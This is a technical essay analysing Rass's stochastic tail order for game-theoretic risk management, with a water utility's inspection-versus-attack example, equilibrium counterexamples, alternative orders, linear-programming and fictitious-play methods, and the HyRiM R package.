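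Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter explicitly, because the proof that one exists does not construct it. Rass argued that this did not matter because, if the moments of one loss are smaller from K onwards, there are only finitely many exceptions and every free ultrafilter gives the same ranking. But this argument depends on the proof with the gap. If the larger moment alternates between the two losses, the positions where X has the larger moment may form a large set under one ultrafilter and a small set under another. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* contains a pair of losses that two ultrafilters rank in opposite ways. A provider could rank every pair with an ultrafilter, but some of the rankings would depend on an arbitrary choice that it could not write down explicitly.

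Some ultrafilters also treat different losses as identical, because two different losses can have infinitely many moments in common. But if two losses between positive bounds agree in their moments of orders n₁, n₂, …, and the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … is infinite, then they have the same distribution. This follows from the Müntz–Szász theorem, which concerns approximating functions with selected powers of x. The tail order therefore never ties two such losses with different distributions, because a tie would require them to agree in all moments from some K onwards.

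### Losses that the order can always rank

The problem does not arise if the losses come from one of these groups:

- losses with finitely many possible values;
- bounded losses whose densities are constant, polynomial or analytic;
- bounded losses whose densities consist of finitely many such pieces.

An analytic function is one that a power series describes around every point. Two different analytic functions can cross only finitely often on a closed, bounded range, so one of them is always higher on the final stretch. This group is large enough for most practical work, since it includes histograms and normal, gamma and Weibull densities restricted to a range between two positive limits.

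The tail order can rank all the cells of a table and still may not be able to rank mixtures of them. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth give three losses that rank in the order F₁, G, F₂, but an even mixture of F₁ and F₂ cannot be ranked against G. In a game, a player could produce such a mixture by tossing a coin to choose between two strategies. This failure cannot occur within any of the three groups above, because mixing losses from one group produces another loss in the same group.

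If a density falls outside these groups, the provider can approximate it with polynomial pieces, as Rass et al. suggest. But even a close approximation can reverse the order of two losses if their probabilities near the top of the range differ by about as much as the approximation error.

Rass extends his order to losses without an upper limit by cutting both distributions off at the same point and requiring the same ranking at every sufficiently high cut-off. He notes that some pairs fail this test. In his example, one loss takes only even values, and the other is that loss plus 1, so it takes only odd values. The odd loss is obviously worse, and the usual stochastic order ranks it as worse. But under Rass's test the ranking changes every time the cut-off rises by 1, because the even loss has the higher maximum at even cut-offs and the odd loss has it at odd ones.

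### A one-in-a-billion chance

The tail order's preferences are a more serious problem than the exotic pairs it cannot rank. Suppose the utility must choose between a repair that costs 10 million for certain and a gamble that costs 11 million with a probability of one in a billion and 1 million otherwise. The tail order ranks the gamble as worse because only the gamble can cost 11 million. Yet the gamble's mean cost is about 1 million, and its first 217 moments are all smaller than those of the certain loss. The ranking depends on the moments from the 218th onwards, which are larger for the gamble.

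Expected utility theory rules out this preference through its continuity axiom, which requires that, for any three ranked options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, a provider that minimises its expected loss considers a certain 3-million repair exactly as bad as a lottery with a 2/9 chance of a 10-million repair and a 7/9 chance of a 1-million repair. If the provider counts a 10-million repair as a loss of 100 million, the chance that makes them equally bad falls to 2/99. Under the tail order, no chance makes them equally bad, because the lottery is worse than the certain 3-million repair whenever the chance of a 10-million repair is above zero, and better when it is zero.

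Bürgin describes the same jump in terms of limits. A repair that costs 10 million with probability 1/n and 1 million otherwise is worse than a sure cost of 3 million for every n. But as n grows, its limit is a sure cost of 1 million, which is better than 3 million. This jump is also why the standard proof that an equilibrium exists fails for the tail order.

With finitely many classes, the tail order violates only one axiom of expected utility, continuity. It ranks every pair consistently, and mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their ranking. If the options are limited, expected utility can even reproduce the order exactly. For example, if every probability in the water utility's comparisons were a whole percentage, a weight of more than 201 for a 10-million repair would be enough. But mixed strategies can produce arbitrarily small differences in probability, so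 no finite weight works for the whole game.

### When strict priority makes sense

Rass defends focusing on large losses by arguing that an infrastructure's natural resilience will probably absorb small disturbances. That is a good reason to give small losses little weight, but it does not explain why a tiny chance of a large loss should outweigh a near-certain loss that is almost as large.

The case for strict priority is stronger when no saving can make up for the worst loss. Bankruptcy is one example, because a company that no longer exists cannot benefit from cheaper repairs. Some people would also refuse to trade deaths against money. Even so, strict priority is hard to maintain. Sending the inspection team out in a van carries a small risk of a fatal accident, so a utility that refused any increase in the risk of death could never send the team out just to save on repairs. Utilities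 accept such risks every day, and most people would think they are right to do so.

Strict priority does less harm when the options differ substantially in their chances of the worst loss. In the water utility's table these chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, and a cautious manager might compare them first. Strict priority becomes a problem when the chances are nearly equal. Suppose a new estimate raises the chance of a 10-million repair in D2/A2 from 10% to 10.1% and lowers the chance of a 1-million repair from 80% to 79.9%. D2/A2 now ranks below D1/A1, although its expected loss is 2.1 million and D1/A1's is 3.5 million. The utility would need roughly 700,000 simulation runs for each cell to distinguish 10% from 10.1% with 95% confidence, and with fewer runs the ranking would depend largely on sampling error.

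### An adjustable order

Alshawish (2021) raises the same objection in *Risk-based Security Management in Critical Infrastructure Organizations*. He compares two options on a scale of ten loss categories. One has a slightly smaller chance of category 10 but larger chances of the other high categories. The tail order ranks this option as better because of the small difference in category 10, but he expects many infrastructure managers to consider it riskier. He also objects that the order is the same for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk.

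His alternative, the tweakable stochastic order, divides the scale into ranges. For each cut point a, the provider calculates a partial mean, which counts only losses of at least a:

c(a) = Σ x · Pr(L = x), summed over all possible losses x ≥ a.

The ranking first compares the partial means for the highest cut point. If they are equal, it moves to the next cut point down, and the last comparison is between the ordinary means. Bürgin shows that the ranking stays the same if the provider calculates each partial mean over its own separate range instead of including all the higher ranges. The result is the tail order if every possible loss has its own range, and the ranking by expected loss if there is only one range.

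With this order, the certain loss of 10 million is no longer preferred to the one-in-a-billion chance of losing 11 million if both amounts fall in the same range, because the partial mean for that range is 10 million for the certain loss and about one cent for the gamble.

An intermediate choice of ranges is not always a compromise between the two extremes, however. Suppose the water utility puts 3-million and 10-million repairs in the same range and leaves 1-million repairs in a lower one:

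| Cell | Chance of 10 million (tail order) | Partial mean from 3 million up | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2/A2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| D1/A1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| D2/A1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| D1/A2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

D1/A1 is better than D1/A2 under both the tail order and the expected loss, but worse under the adjustable order, with a partial mean of 3.4 against 3.3. This is because that order's first comparison leaves out 1-million repairs, which make up 60% of the cases in D1/A2. Leaving them out is reasonable if the utility can easily absorb a 1-million repair, but it makes little sense if the utility merely wants something less pessimistic than the tail order.

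To choose the cut points, Alshawish starts with a function u that describes how bad the decision-maker considers each loss, scaled to run from 0 to 1. He divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal steps and places a cut point at each loss where u reaches the next step. For the number of ranges, he suggests the number of categories in the provider's existing risk process, typically three to five. With four ranges and losses L from 0 to 10 million, three attitudes give the following cut points:

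| Attitude | Function u (L in millions) | Cut points between ranges, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | (L/10)² | 5.0, 7.1, 8.7 |
| Risk-neutral | L/10 | 2.5, 5.0, 7.5 |
| Risk-seeking | √(L/10) | 0.6, 2.5, 5.6 |

A risk-averse provider therefore distinguishes more finely between large losses, and a risk-seeking one between small losses. But the function only determines where the cut points go. The highest range has absolute priority over the others whatever the function's shape, so continuity still fails whenever there is more than one range.

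The problem is clearest in the risk-neutral case. With a cut point at 7.5 million euros, the adjustable order ranks a 1% chance of losing 8 million, and otherwise nothing, as worse than a certain loss of 7 million. A truly risk-neutral provider would choose the gamble, because its expected loss is only 80,000 euros. To get that result from the adjustable order, the provider would have to use a single range, however many categories its risk process has.

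## When no pair of strategies is stable

With three possible repair costs, the tail order can rank any two outcomes of the water utility's game, but that does not guarantee an equilibrium. In his 2015 report, Rass tried to prove that one always exists, but the water utility's table is a counterexample.

### The 2015 argument

Rass relied on Glicksberg's theorem, which extends John Nash's result that every finite game with numerical payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theorem requires each player's set of strategies to be compact (for lists of probabilities, this means closed and bounded) and the payoffs to change continuously with the strategies. The first condition is easy to check. For the second, Rass argued that an outcome strictly between two others in the ranking stays between them after any sufficiently small change in the players' probabilities.

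Bürgin objects that Glicksberg's theorem assumes real-valued payoffs, so it does not apply to a ranking of distributions. The provider also cannot convert the ranking into suitable numbers, because no continuous numerical score reproduces a lexicographic comparison.

The continuity argument is also wrong. Suppose the team is always at the pumping station and the attacker tosses a coin. The chance of a 10-million repair is then 20% and the chance of a 3-million repair is 45%. This outcome lies between two others with the same 20% chance of a 10-million repair but 40% and 50% chances of a 3-million one. If the attacker changes his probabilities at all, the 20% changes and the outcome leaves that range. Rass's proof picks a change small enough that its effect is less than the distance to the nearer bound. This is always possible with real numbers, but with the hyperreal numbers he used, the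 distance can be infinitely small compared with the effect of any real change.

### Best replies that jump

The usual proof of Nash's theorem uses a result called Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It looks for a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so it does not strictly need numerical payoffs. But if an action remains a best reply while the opponent's strategy approaches some limit, it must also be a best reply to the limit itself. Bürgin shows that this condition fails under a lexicographic order. In the water utility, it fails as the share of days the team spends at the pumping station falls towards one third:

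| Days at the pumping station | Chance of 10 million, attack on station (A1) | Chance of 10 million, attack on control centre (A2) | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 16.50% | 17.00% | A2 |
| 34% | 16.60% | 16.80% | A2 |
| 33.4% | 16.66% | 16.68% | A2 |
| exactly 1/3 | 16.67% | 16.67% | A1 |

At exactly one third, the two attacks are equally likely to cause a 10-million repair, so the attacker compares the chances of a 3-million repair, which are 73.3% for A1 and 10% for A2. His best reply therefore jumps from always striking the control centre to always striking the station.

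### Why the water utility has no equilibrium

Suppose the game had an equilibrium. Neither player could then shift the chance of a 10-million repair in their own favour by switching strategies, because under the tail order such a shift outweighs any change in smaller repairs. The same strategies would therefore also be an equilibrium of the threshold game, in which only 10-million repairs count. In that game's only equilibrium, the defender plays (1/3, 2/3) and the attacker plays (2/3, 1/3).

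But both players can improve on this pair in the full game:

| | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the threshold strategies | 0.311 | 0.522 | 0.167 |
| Attacker switches to A1 | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.167 |
| Defender switches to D2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The chance of a 10-million repair stays at 1/6 in every row. The chance of a 3-million repair is 52.2% at the only candidate for an equilibrium, but the attacker can raise it to 73.3% by always striking the station, and the defender can lower it to 50% by always inspecting the control centre. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

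In a game with expected losses, players at a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they use, so they have no reason to change. In the water utility, those actions are equal only in their chance of a 10-million repair, and the chance of a 3-million repair gives the players a reason to prefer one action over another.

The best replies also show that no pair of strategies is stable. The attacker's best reply is A1 if the team is at the station on at most a third of days, and A2 otherwise. The defender's best reply is D1 if more than two thirds of attacks hit the station, and D2 otherwise. Each best reply is a single action, so an equilibrium would have to be a pair of fixed actions. But the attacker's best reply to D1 is A2, the defender's best reply to A2 is D2, the attacker's best reply to D2 is A1, and the defender's best reply to A1 is D1.

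Changing the amounts of money would not help as long as their order stays the same. Using continuous losses does not help either. Bürgin notes that spreading each loss over a narrow enough range leaves the ranking, and therefore the problem, unchanged.

### Would the players really switch?

*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2021), a correction that Rass's group wrote jointly with Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, accepts that such games can lack an equilibrium. But it argues that a player who switches strategies should expect the opponent to respond. If the water utility's attacker always strikes the station, the team can stay there, which cuts the chance of a 10-million repair from 16.7% to 10%. The attacker would then be worse off, because he cares more about that lost chance than about the extra 3-million repairs.

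This is plausible in a long contest where each side can see what the other is doing. It is less convincing for an attacker who strikes once, or who stops before the utility notices a pattern. It also changes the meaning of equilibrium, which normally requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A utility that wants protection against the next attack has to allow for the attacker's switch to A1.

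### An equilibrium with infinitesimal probabilities

*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* points out that an equilibrium still exists if the players' probabilities may themselves be hyperreal numbers. The water utility shows what this means. If it ranks outcomes by their k-th moment alone, each cell contains one number, and the game has an ordinary equilibrium. The defender then inspects the station with probability

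p₁ = (0.1 × 10ᵏ + 0.6 × 3ᵏ − 0.7) / (0.3 × 10ᵏ − 0.1 × 3ᵏ − 0.2).

The defender's probability is 84% for k = 1, 50.9% for k = 2, 38.9% for k = 3 and 33.335% for k = 10. The whole sequence, read as a hyperreal number, is the defender's equilibrium probability. It exceeds one third by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every positive real number.

A utility cannot schedule an infinitesimal number of extra visits. If it rounds the probability to exactly one third, it loses the equilibrium. It can carry out the equilibrium at k = 10, but it is then maximising expected utility instead of following the tail order, with a 10-million repair counting about 170,000 times as much as a 3-million one. *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games* (Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini, 2021) extends linear programming to games with infinite and infinitesimal payoffs, but an exact solution does not make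 infinitesimal probabilities any easier to use.

### What each player can still guarantee

The water utility does not need an equilibrium to have a best worst case. If it inspects the station on more or less than a third of days, the attacker can raise the chance of a 10-million repair above 1/6. Its best guarantee therefore comes from (1/3, 2/3). The worst attack against this defence is A1, so

L(p*, q) ≼ L(p*, A1) for every q,

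where p* = (1/3, 2/3), L is the outcome distribution and ≼ means "no worse for the defender". The distribution on the right has a 73.3% chance of a 3-million repair and a 16.7% chance of a 10-million one.

The attacker gets the best guarantee by playing (2/3, 1/3), since any other mixture would let the defender reduce the chance of a 10-million repair below 1/6. The defender's best reply is D2, which leaves a 50% chance of a 3-million repair. If the players compared only expected losses, the attacker's and defender's guarantees would be equal by von Neumann's theorem. Here the two guarantees give the same chance of a 10-million repair, but their chances of a 3-million repair differ by 23 percentage points, so the game has no single value.

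If the utility computes both players' threshold strategies and budgets for the resulting outcome as its worst case, it will plan for a 52.2% chance of a 3-million repair and an expected loss of 3.54 million. But the attacker can raise these figures to 73.3% and 3.97 million.

The gap also gives each player a reason to find out the other's probabilities first. If the attacker knows the utility's probabilities and responds to them, the utility can limit the chance of a 3-million repair to 73.3% at best. If the utility knows the attacker's probabilities and responds to them, it can limit that chance to 50%. Under expected losses, neither player gained anything by knowing the other's equilibrium probabilities.

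A utility could exploit the preferences of an attacker who strictly follows the tail order. If it inspects the station on 34% of days, he switches to the control centre because the chance of a 10-million repair is 16.8% there and 16.6% at the station. The chance of a 3-million repair then falls to 10%, and the expected loss falls to 2.71 million. Under the tail order, this is still worse for the utility than its guarantee, because the chance of a 10-million repair has risen from 16.67% to 16.8%, an increase many managers would gladly accept. The utility cannot count on this switch, however, because an attacker who just wants to cause expensive repairs would keep striking the station.

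### Games without a best guarantee

A finite zero-sum game with lexicographic preferences may have no equilibrium, and one or both players may have no minimax strategy, meaning no strategy with the best worst case. Fishburn (1971) showed this in *On the foundations of game theory*, although Robert Thrall had called such preferences "perfectly satisfactory for game theory" in 1954. Fifty years after Fishburn's paper, *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* described the lack of equilibria as probably folk knowledge but reported finding no published example.

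A different loss table for the utility shows how the best guarantee can disappear. The three numbers are again the probabilities of repairs costing 1, 3 and 10 million:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| D2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

As long as the defender sometimes plays D2, the chance of a 10-million repair is 20% under A1 and less under A2, so A1 is the worse attack. The chance of a 3-million repair under A1 is 0.5 − 0.4p₁, which is 14% if the defender plays D1 nine times in ten and 10.4% if it does so 99 times in 100. The defender therefore always does better by playing D1 more often, provided it still sometimes plays D2. If it plays only D1, both attacks have a 20% chance of a 10-million repair, the attacker switches to A2, and the chance of a 3-million repair rises to 60%.

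No probability of playing D1 is therefore optimal, though this matters little in practice. The utility can come within 0.4 percentage points of the unreachable limit by playing D1 99% of the time, but it should not round that up to 100%.

### When an equilibrium does exist

Bürgin works out conditions for an equilibrium in two-player games with finitely many loss classes. He treats each class as a separate game, in which the payoff is the probability of a loss in that class:

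- An equilibrium of the full game must be an equilibrium of the worst-class game.
- An equilibrium of the worst-class game is an equilibrium of the full game if it is also one in every lower class.
- An equilibrium of the full game must remain one in every lower class after the modeller deletes the actions that neither player uses.

Deleting the unused actions matters because an action that looks attractive in a lower class may leave the player who switches to it worse off in the worst class. But if an unused action ties for best in the worst class, a player may still switch to it, so passing the last test does not always guarantee an equilibrium.

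The conditions are easy to meet when the worst-class game has a stable pair of fixed actions and no ties. Deleting the unused actions then leaves a single cell, so neither player has another action to switch to. The conditions are much harder to meet when the players randomise. All the attacks in use must give the same probability of every loss class against the defender's strategy, and all the defences in use must do the same against the attacker's strategy. With expected losses, only the averages have to match. In the water utility, the threshold defence gives a 3-million repair a 73.3% chance under one attack and 10% under the other, so the loss distributions differ greatly.

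Some realistic tables do have mixed equilibria. This happens if a successful attack has the same loss distribution at every site, a failed attack has another, and the defence changes only the chance of success. Each cell is then a mixture of the same two distributions, and a higher chance of success is always worse for the defender. The players are therefore competing only over the chance of success, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The same is true if the provider uses only two loss classes, because the chance of the worse class then determines the whole distribution. The water utility fits neither case because its two sites fail in different ways and it has three loss classes.

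### How often random games have one

Bürgin also asks how common equilibria are when the table's entries are random. Each cell contains a list of at least two numbers, which the players compare lexicographically, and he draws every number independently from the same continuous distribution. The probability that a mixed equilibrium exists is then zero. The highest-priority numbers determine the players' probabilities in such an equilibrium. Those probabilities would also have to make a player indifferent on the next numbers, which requires an exact equation that independent continuous draws satisfy with probability zero.

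Only stable pairs of fixed actions remain. For a zero-sum game in which the players have l and n actions, the probability of an equilibrium is therefore

l! n!/(l + n − 1)!.

The earlier formula gives the probability that a table of random numbers has a stable pair of fixed actions. This probability falls from two thirds for a two-by-two table to about 4% for a five-by-five table, and it approaches zero as both lists of actions grow. A table with two defences and ten attacks has such a pair with probability 2/11, or about 18%.

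These figures do not directly apply to loss distributions, because the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1 and so cannot be independent. With two loss classes, the result would be wrong, since an equilibrium always exists. With three or more, the probability of the second-worst class can still vary when that of the worst class is fixed, so the reason for expecting mixed equilibria to be rare still holds.

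The percentages also don't show how likely a provider's own table is to have an equilibrium, because real tables have structure. In a contest over where to send guards, this structure often rules out a stable pair of fixed actions. If guarding the attacked site always lowers the chance of the worst loss, and the attacker can always raise that chance by striking the unguarded site instead, a two-by-two table has no such pair, whatever the exact numbers. The two-thirds figure for random tables is then far too high. But if one site is so vulnerable that an attack there is always worst for the defender, even when the team is guarding it, the attacker will always choose that site and the defender can settle on the best reply.

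Rounded estimates also produce exact ties, which have probability zero in Bürgin's random tables. If ten experts each name one loss class, every probability is a multiple of 10%, so two distributions can easily match by chance. An equilibrium that depends on such a match may disappear when an eleventh expert answers. The water utility's lack of an equilibrium is more robust, because it persists under any sufficiently small change to the probabilities in the table.

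## Computing a defence when there is no equilibrium

The water utility's game has no equilibrium under the tail order, but its inspection team still needs a schedule. Several procedures will produce one, but they offer different guarantees and, on some tables, produce different defences.

### Minimising one loss class at a time

The most direct method is a series of linear programs, one for each loss class, starting with the worst. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* sets it out in these steps:

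1. Find the defence that minimises the greatest probability of the worst class over all attacks. Call this minimum v₁.
2. Among the defences that keep that probability at or below v₁ against every attack, find one that minimises the greatest probability of the next class. Call this minimum v₂.
3. Keep both bounds, move down to the next class, and continue in the same way.

Let a_ij^(k) be the probability of the k-th worst class in cell (i, j). The k-th program is then

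minimise v_k, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ a_ij^(k) ≤ v_k for every attack j, and Σᵢ pᵢ a_ij^(l) ≤ v_l for every attack j and every l < k,

where the pᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. Every program has a solution, because the answer to the previous one still satisfies the old constraints. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the table and the number of classes.

For the water utility, the first program gives the threshold defence (1/3, 2/3) and v₁ = 16.7%. No other defence meets this bound, so the second program leaves the defence unchanged and only computes the greatest chance of a 3-million repair, v₂ = 73.3%.

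Both bounds hold against every attack in the table and every mixture of them, whatever the attacker wants. No defence can achieve a lower v₁, or a lower v₂ without raising v₁. The method needs no equilibrium because the defender plans against all the attacks at once instead of looking for a stable pair of strategies.

The drawback of this method is that the first program often determines the defence by itself. Unless the table contains ties, the worst-class game usually has a single best defence, so the lower classes have no influence on the choice. A provider can take the lower classes into account by relaxing the first bound. For example, if the water utility accepts a 20% chance of a 10-million repair and then minimises the greatest expected loss, it inspects the station on half of all days, and its greatest expected loss falls from 3.97 to 3.85 million.

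### Which attacks count in the later steps

Under the tail order, an attack that stays below v₁ is less harmful than one that reaches it, however many medium-sized losses it causes. It might seem that step 2 should ignore such attacks, but the published programs count every attack in every step. The water utility gets the same answer either way, because both attacks reach 16.7%. The choice does matter for the table that left the defender without a best guarantee under the tail order:

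| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| D2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

Here v₁ is 20%, and every defence achieves it. If step 2 counts both attacks, the greatest chance of a 3-million repair is the larger of 0.5 − 0.4p₁ and 0.1 + 0.5p₁. This maximum is smallest at p₁ = 4/9, which gives v₂ = 32.2%.

Suppose the modeller drops A2 instead, because it stays below 20% for every p₁ below 1. The program then minimises only 0.5 − 0.4p₁, and its solution is always to play D1, with a calculated 10% chance of a 3-million repair. But as shown earlier, A2 can then raise that chance to 60%.

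Playing D1 nine times in ten avoids this problem, and the tail order ranks it above playing D1 four times in nine. Under A1, the worse attack, it reduces the chance of a 3-million repair from 32.2% to 14%. But its greatest expected loss is 3.81 million, compared with 3.44 million at 4/9, because A2 now often leads to expensive repairs too. Counting all attacks therefore departs from the tail order, but that looks sensible here, and counting them all guarantees that the procedure always produces an answer.

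If an attack is below the first bound, step 2 may also reduce its chance of a 3-million repair by raising its chance of a 10-million one, which the bound still allows. The last program minimises the chance of the cheapest repair. A provider can avoid both problems by using cumulative probabilities, so that step 2 minimises the greatest chance of a repair costing 3 million or more. In the table above, this changes p₁ from 4/9 to 1/2.

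### The lexicographic Nash equilibrium

Rass, König and Schauer also define a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, in which each player narrows down the best replies to the opponent's strategy in stages. The player first finds all the strategies that do best in the worst class, then keeps whichever of these do best in the next class, and so on. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium in this sense if each one remains after every stage against the other.

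Taken literally, this definition does not help. The strategies that survive every stage are simply the best replies under the tail order, so the pair would be an ordinary equilibrium, which may not exist. The existence proof actually constructs something else:

1. Find all the equilibria of the worst-class game. In a zero-sum game, the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's from another also form an equilibrium, so each player has a separate set of optimal strategies. Both sets are convex, closed and bounded.
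2. Let the players play the next class's game, but only with strategies from these sets. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, because the payoff at this stage is a single probability that changes continuously with the strategies.
3. Narrow the sets to the optimal strategies of this restricted game, and repeat for each lower class.

This argument works for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, combining players' strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium, so the first step of the proof could fail.

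The restriction in step 2 makes the result weaker than an ordinary equilibrium. In the water utility, each player has only one optimal strategy in the worst-class game, so the procedure ends with the two threshold strategies, even though either player can still gain by switching to another strategy.

The paper accepts that a player may gain by changing strategy alone, as long as the opponent could respond by making a more important class of loss worse for that player. It accepts this because the opponent can be expected to respond. In the counterexample that the paper credits to Bürgin and his co-authors, the attacker can raise the chance of a medium loss from 20% to 25% by always using the first attack, but the defender could then cut the chance of a high loss from 30% to 10%.

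The paper presents the successive linear programs as a way to compute this equilibrium, but the programs and the equilibrium can give different defences. In the table with ties, every defence is optimal in the worst-class game, while the attacker's only optimal strategy is A1. If the attacker may use only A1 in the next stage, the defender always plays D1 and expects a 10% chance of a 3-million repair. The linear programs still allow for A2, so they recommend D1 only four times in nine. Their defence is safer because its bounds hold whether or not the attacker fears a response.

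### Using the disappointment rate as a second goal

The staged approach also works with goals other than loss classes, such as the expected loss followed by the disappointment rate, which Rass, König and Schauer propose as a secondary goal.

All equilibria of the expected-loss game have the same value v. The provider can therefore make a second table that gives the chance of a loss above v in each cell, and minimise its greatest value as in step 2 of the linear programs. For the water utility, v is 3.612 million, so only a 10-million repair exceeds it. The expected-loss game has only one equilibrium, so this second goal cannot change the defence. At that equilibrium, 15.9% of attacks will cause a loss above v.

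An example in the software manual *Package ‘HyRiM’* (Rass, Koenig and Alshawish, 2022) fills the second table with each cell's own disappointment rate, which compares losses with that cell's mean instead of with v. The mean of D2/A2 is only 2.1 million, so a 3-million repair counts as a disappointment there, and the cell's rate is 20% instead of 10%. Averaging these rates does not give the game's disappointment rate. If both players choose by coin toss, the average is 20%, but the true rate is 17.5%.

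### Segmenting the losses

Bürgin avoids the problem of the missing equilibrium by giving up strict priority. As in Alshawish's adjustable order, he divides the loss scale into ranges and calculates a partial mean for each, but he treats each partial mean as a separate objective instead of comparing the ranges from the top down.

With several objectives, a Pareto–Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player, by changing alone, can improve one objective without worsening another. Lloyd Shapley and Fred Rigby showed in 1959 how to find such equilibria by turning the objectives into a weighted sum. Bürgin applies their method in four steps:

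1. Choose the cut points between the ranges.
2. Calculate the partial means for every cell.
3. Give each range a positive weight and add up the weighted partial means, so that each cell contains one number.
4. Solve the resulting zero-sum game with a linear program.

Any positive weights lead to an equilibrium, but there may be infinitely many equilibria to choose from. Bürgin generated random games with three actions per player and plotted 10,000 equilibria for each. In every game some were far apart, and he concluded that the user should supply the weights.

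If the water utility gives each repair cost its own range, the method is the same as giving large losses more weight in an expected-utility calculation. With weights of 1, 1 and 10, a 10-million repair counts as 100 million, and the team inspects the station on 37.6% of days.

The cut points can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the utility puts 3-million and 10-million repairs in one range with a weight of 10, and leaves 1-million repairs with a weight of 1. The table becomes:

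| | A1: attack the pumping station | A2: attack the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| D1: inspect the pumping station | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| D2: inspect the control centre | 41.1 | 13.8 |

The attacker now does best by always striking the station, and the team should always inspect it. Moving one cut point raised the station's share of inspections from 37.6% to 100%, because a 3-million repair is now also weighted at ten times its cost.

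For the chosen ranges and weights, the defence gives the best possible guarantee on the weighted total, even if the attacker has other aims. But the provider has to choose exact weights, which the tail order was meant to avoid.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play searches for a solution by repeating the game. In each round, both players choose a best reply to how often the opponent has played each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game whose payoffs are real numbers, the players' frequencies approach optimal strategies. The method appealed to Rass because it mainly requires comparing distributions, whereas arithmetic with hyperreal numbers is impractical.

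Suppose the water utility and its attacker both start at the pumping station and then follow the tail order. After ten rounds, the team has visited the station twice and the attacker has struck it five times. In the long run, the frequencies converge to the threshold strategies, in which the team is at the station a third of the time and the attacker strikes it two thirds of the time. They converge because a best reply under the tail order is also a best reply in the worst-class game, to which Robinson's theorem applies. The limit is not an equilibrium of the full game, because that game has no equilibrium.

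Rass (2018), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Two)*, reported that fictitious play can fail when the payoffs are distributions. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* repeats his example, in which the mean losses are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defence 2 | 3 | 1 |

If these losses were certain, the defender would use Defence 1 in 40% of rounds, and the game would have a value of 2.6. Rass instead lets each loss vary slightly around its mean. Fictitious play then gets stuck, with the defender choosing Defence 2 in every round. (The paper's text says that the first row is repeated, but its result, (0, 1), is the second row, and so is the result of its algorithm.)

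Only Defence 1 against Attack 2 can cause a loss near 5. Once the attacker has used Attack 2, the record of past attacks gives Defence 1 some chance of such a loss, so the defender avoids Defence 1 from then on. Similarly, once the defender has used Defence 1, the attacker keeps choosing Attack 2 in the hope of a loss near 5. Because the defender now avoids Defence 1, Attack 2 causes a loss of only about 1, while Attack 1 would cause a loss of about 3.

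The paper calls the result "not plausible or meaningful". That fairly describes the attacker's behaviour, but Defence 2 is the best choice under the tail order because it never leads to a loss much above 3, whereas any use of Defence 1 allows a loss near 5. A defender who finds this too cautious is objecting to the tail order itself, and a better algorithm would not resolve that objection.

The paper traces the failure to Robinson's proof. The number of rounds the proof requires grows with the largest entry in the table. If the entries are hyperreal numbers that represent sequences of moments, the largest entry is infinite, so no finite number of rounds is enough. The paper also argues that the players would need infinitely many rounds to settle the worst class, and that a single step to improve the next class would then disturb the worst class and force them to start again.

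For these reasons, a computer cannot reach the hyperreal equilibrium this way, but the frequencies can still settle. In Rass's example, as in the water utility, they approach a solution of the worst-class game, where the worst class consists of losses near 5. Rass and colleagues likewise found in their 2021 correction that fictitious play converges if the players ignore tiny differences between payoffs, but not to a Nash equilibrium.

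One remedy is to spread every distribution over the same range with Gaussian curves. Every cell then has a positive density at the upper end, and fictitious play effectively uses a table of those densities. But the result depends on the curves' width. If the modeller cuts off all the curves in Rass's example at 5 and rescales them, the solution uses Defence 1 about 6% of the time when the standard deviation is 1 and 26% when it is 2.

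### What the HyRiM package does

Early versions of HyRiM, the package for the statistics language R that came out of the European project, used fictitious play. Rass and König explain that version 2.0.0 replaced it with linear programs. According to their page on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, version 2.0.2 was released in December 2022 and was still current in May 2026.

To set up a game, the user supplies the numbers of defences, attacks and goals, and a loss distribution for each cell and goal. A distribution can come from raw observations, such as expert ratings, or from a list of probabilities. The package numbers discrete loss classes from 1 upwards, so if the water utility entered its three repair costs as classes, the reported means would be average class numbers, not millions of euros. The distributions must be either all discrete or all continuous, and no discrete class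 may be empty.

For continuous losses, the package represents each distribution by its density and derivatives at a cut-off point and compares these numbers lexicographically. In one of Rass and König's examples, lowering the cut-off to 5 changes the recommendation from always using the second defence to always using the first.

The main function, mgss, returns:

- the recommended probabilities for the defences;
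- a worst-case mixed attack for each goal;
- a loss distribution for each goal, which the package calls an assurance;
- if requested, the attacker's best reply to the recommended defence.

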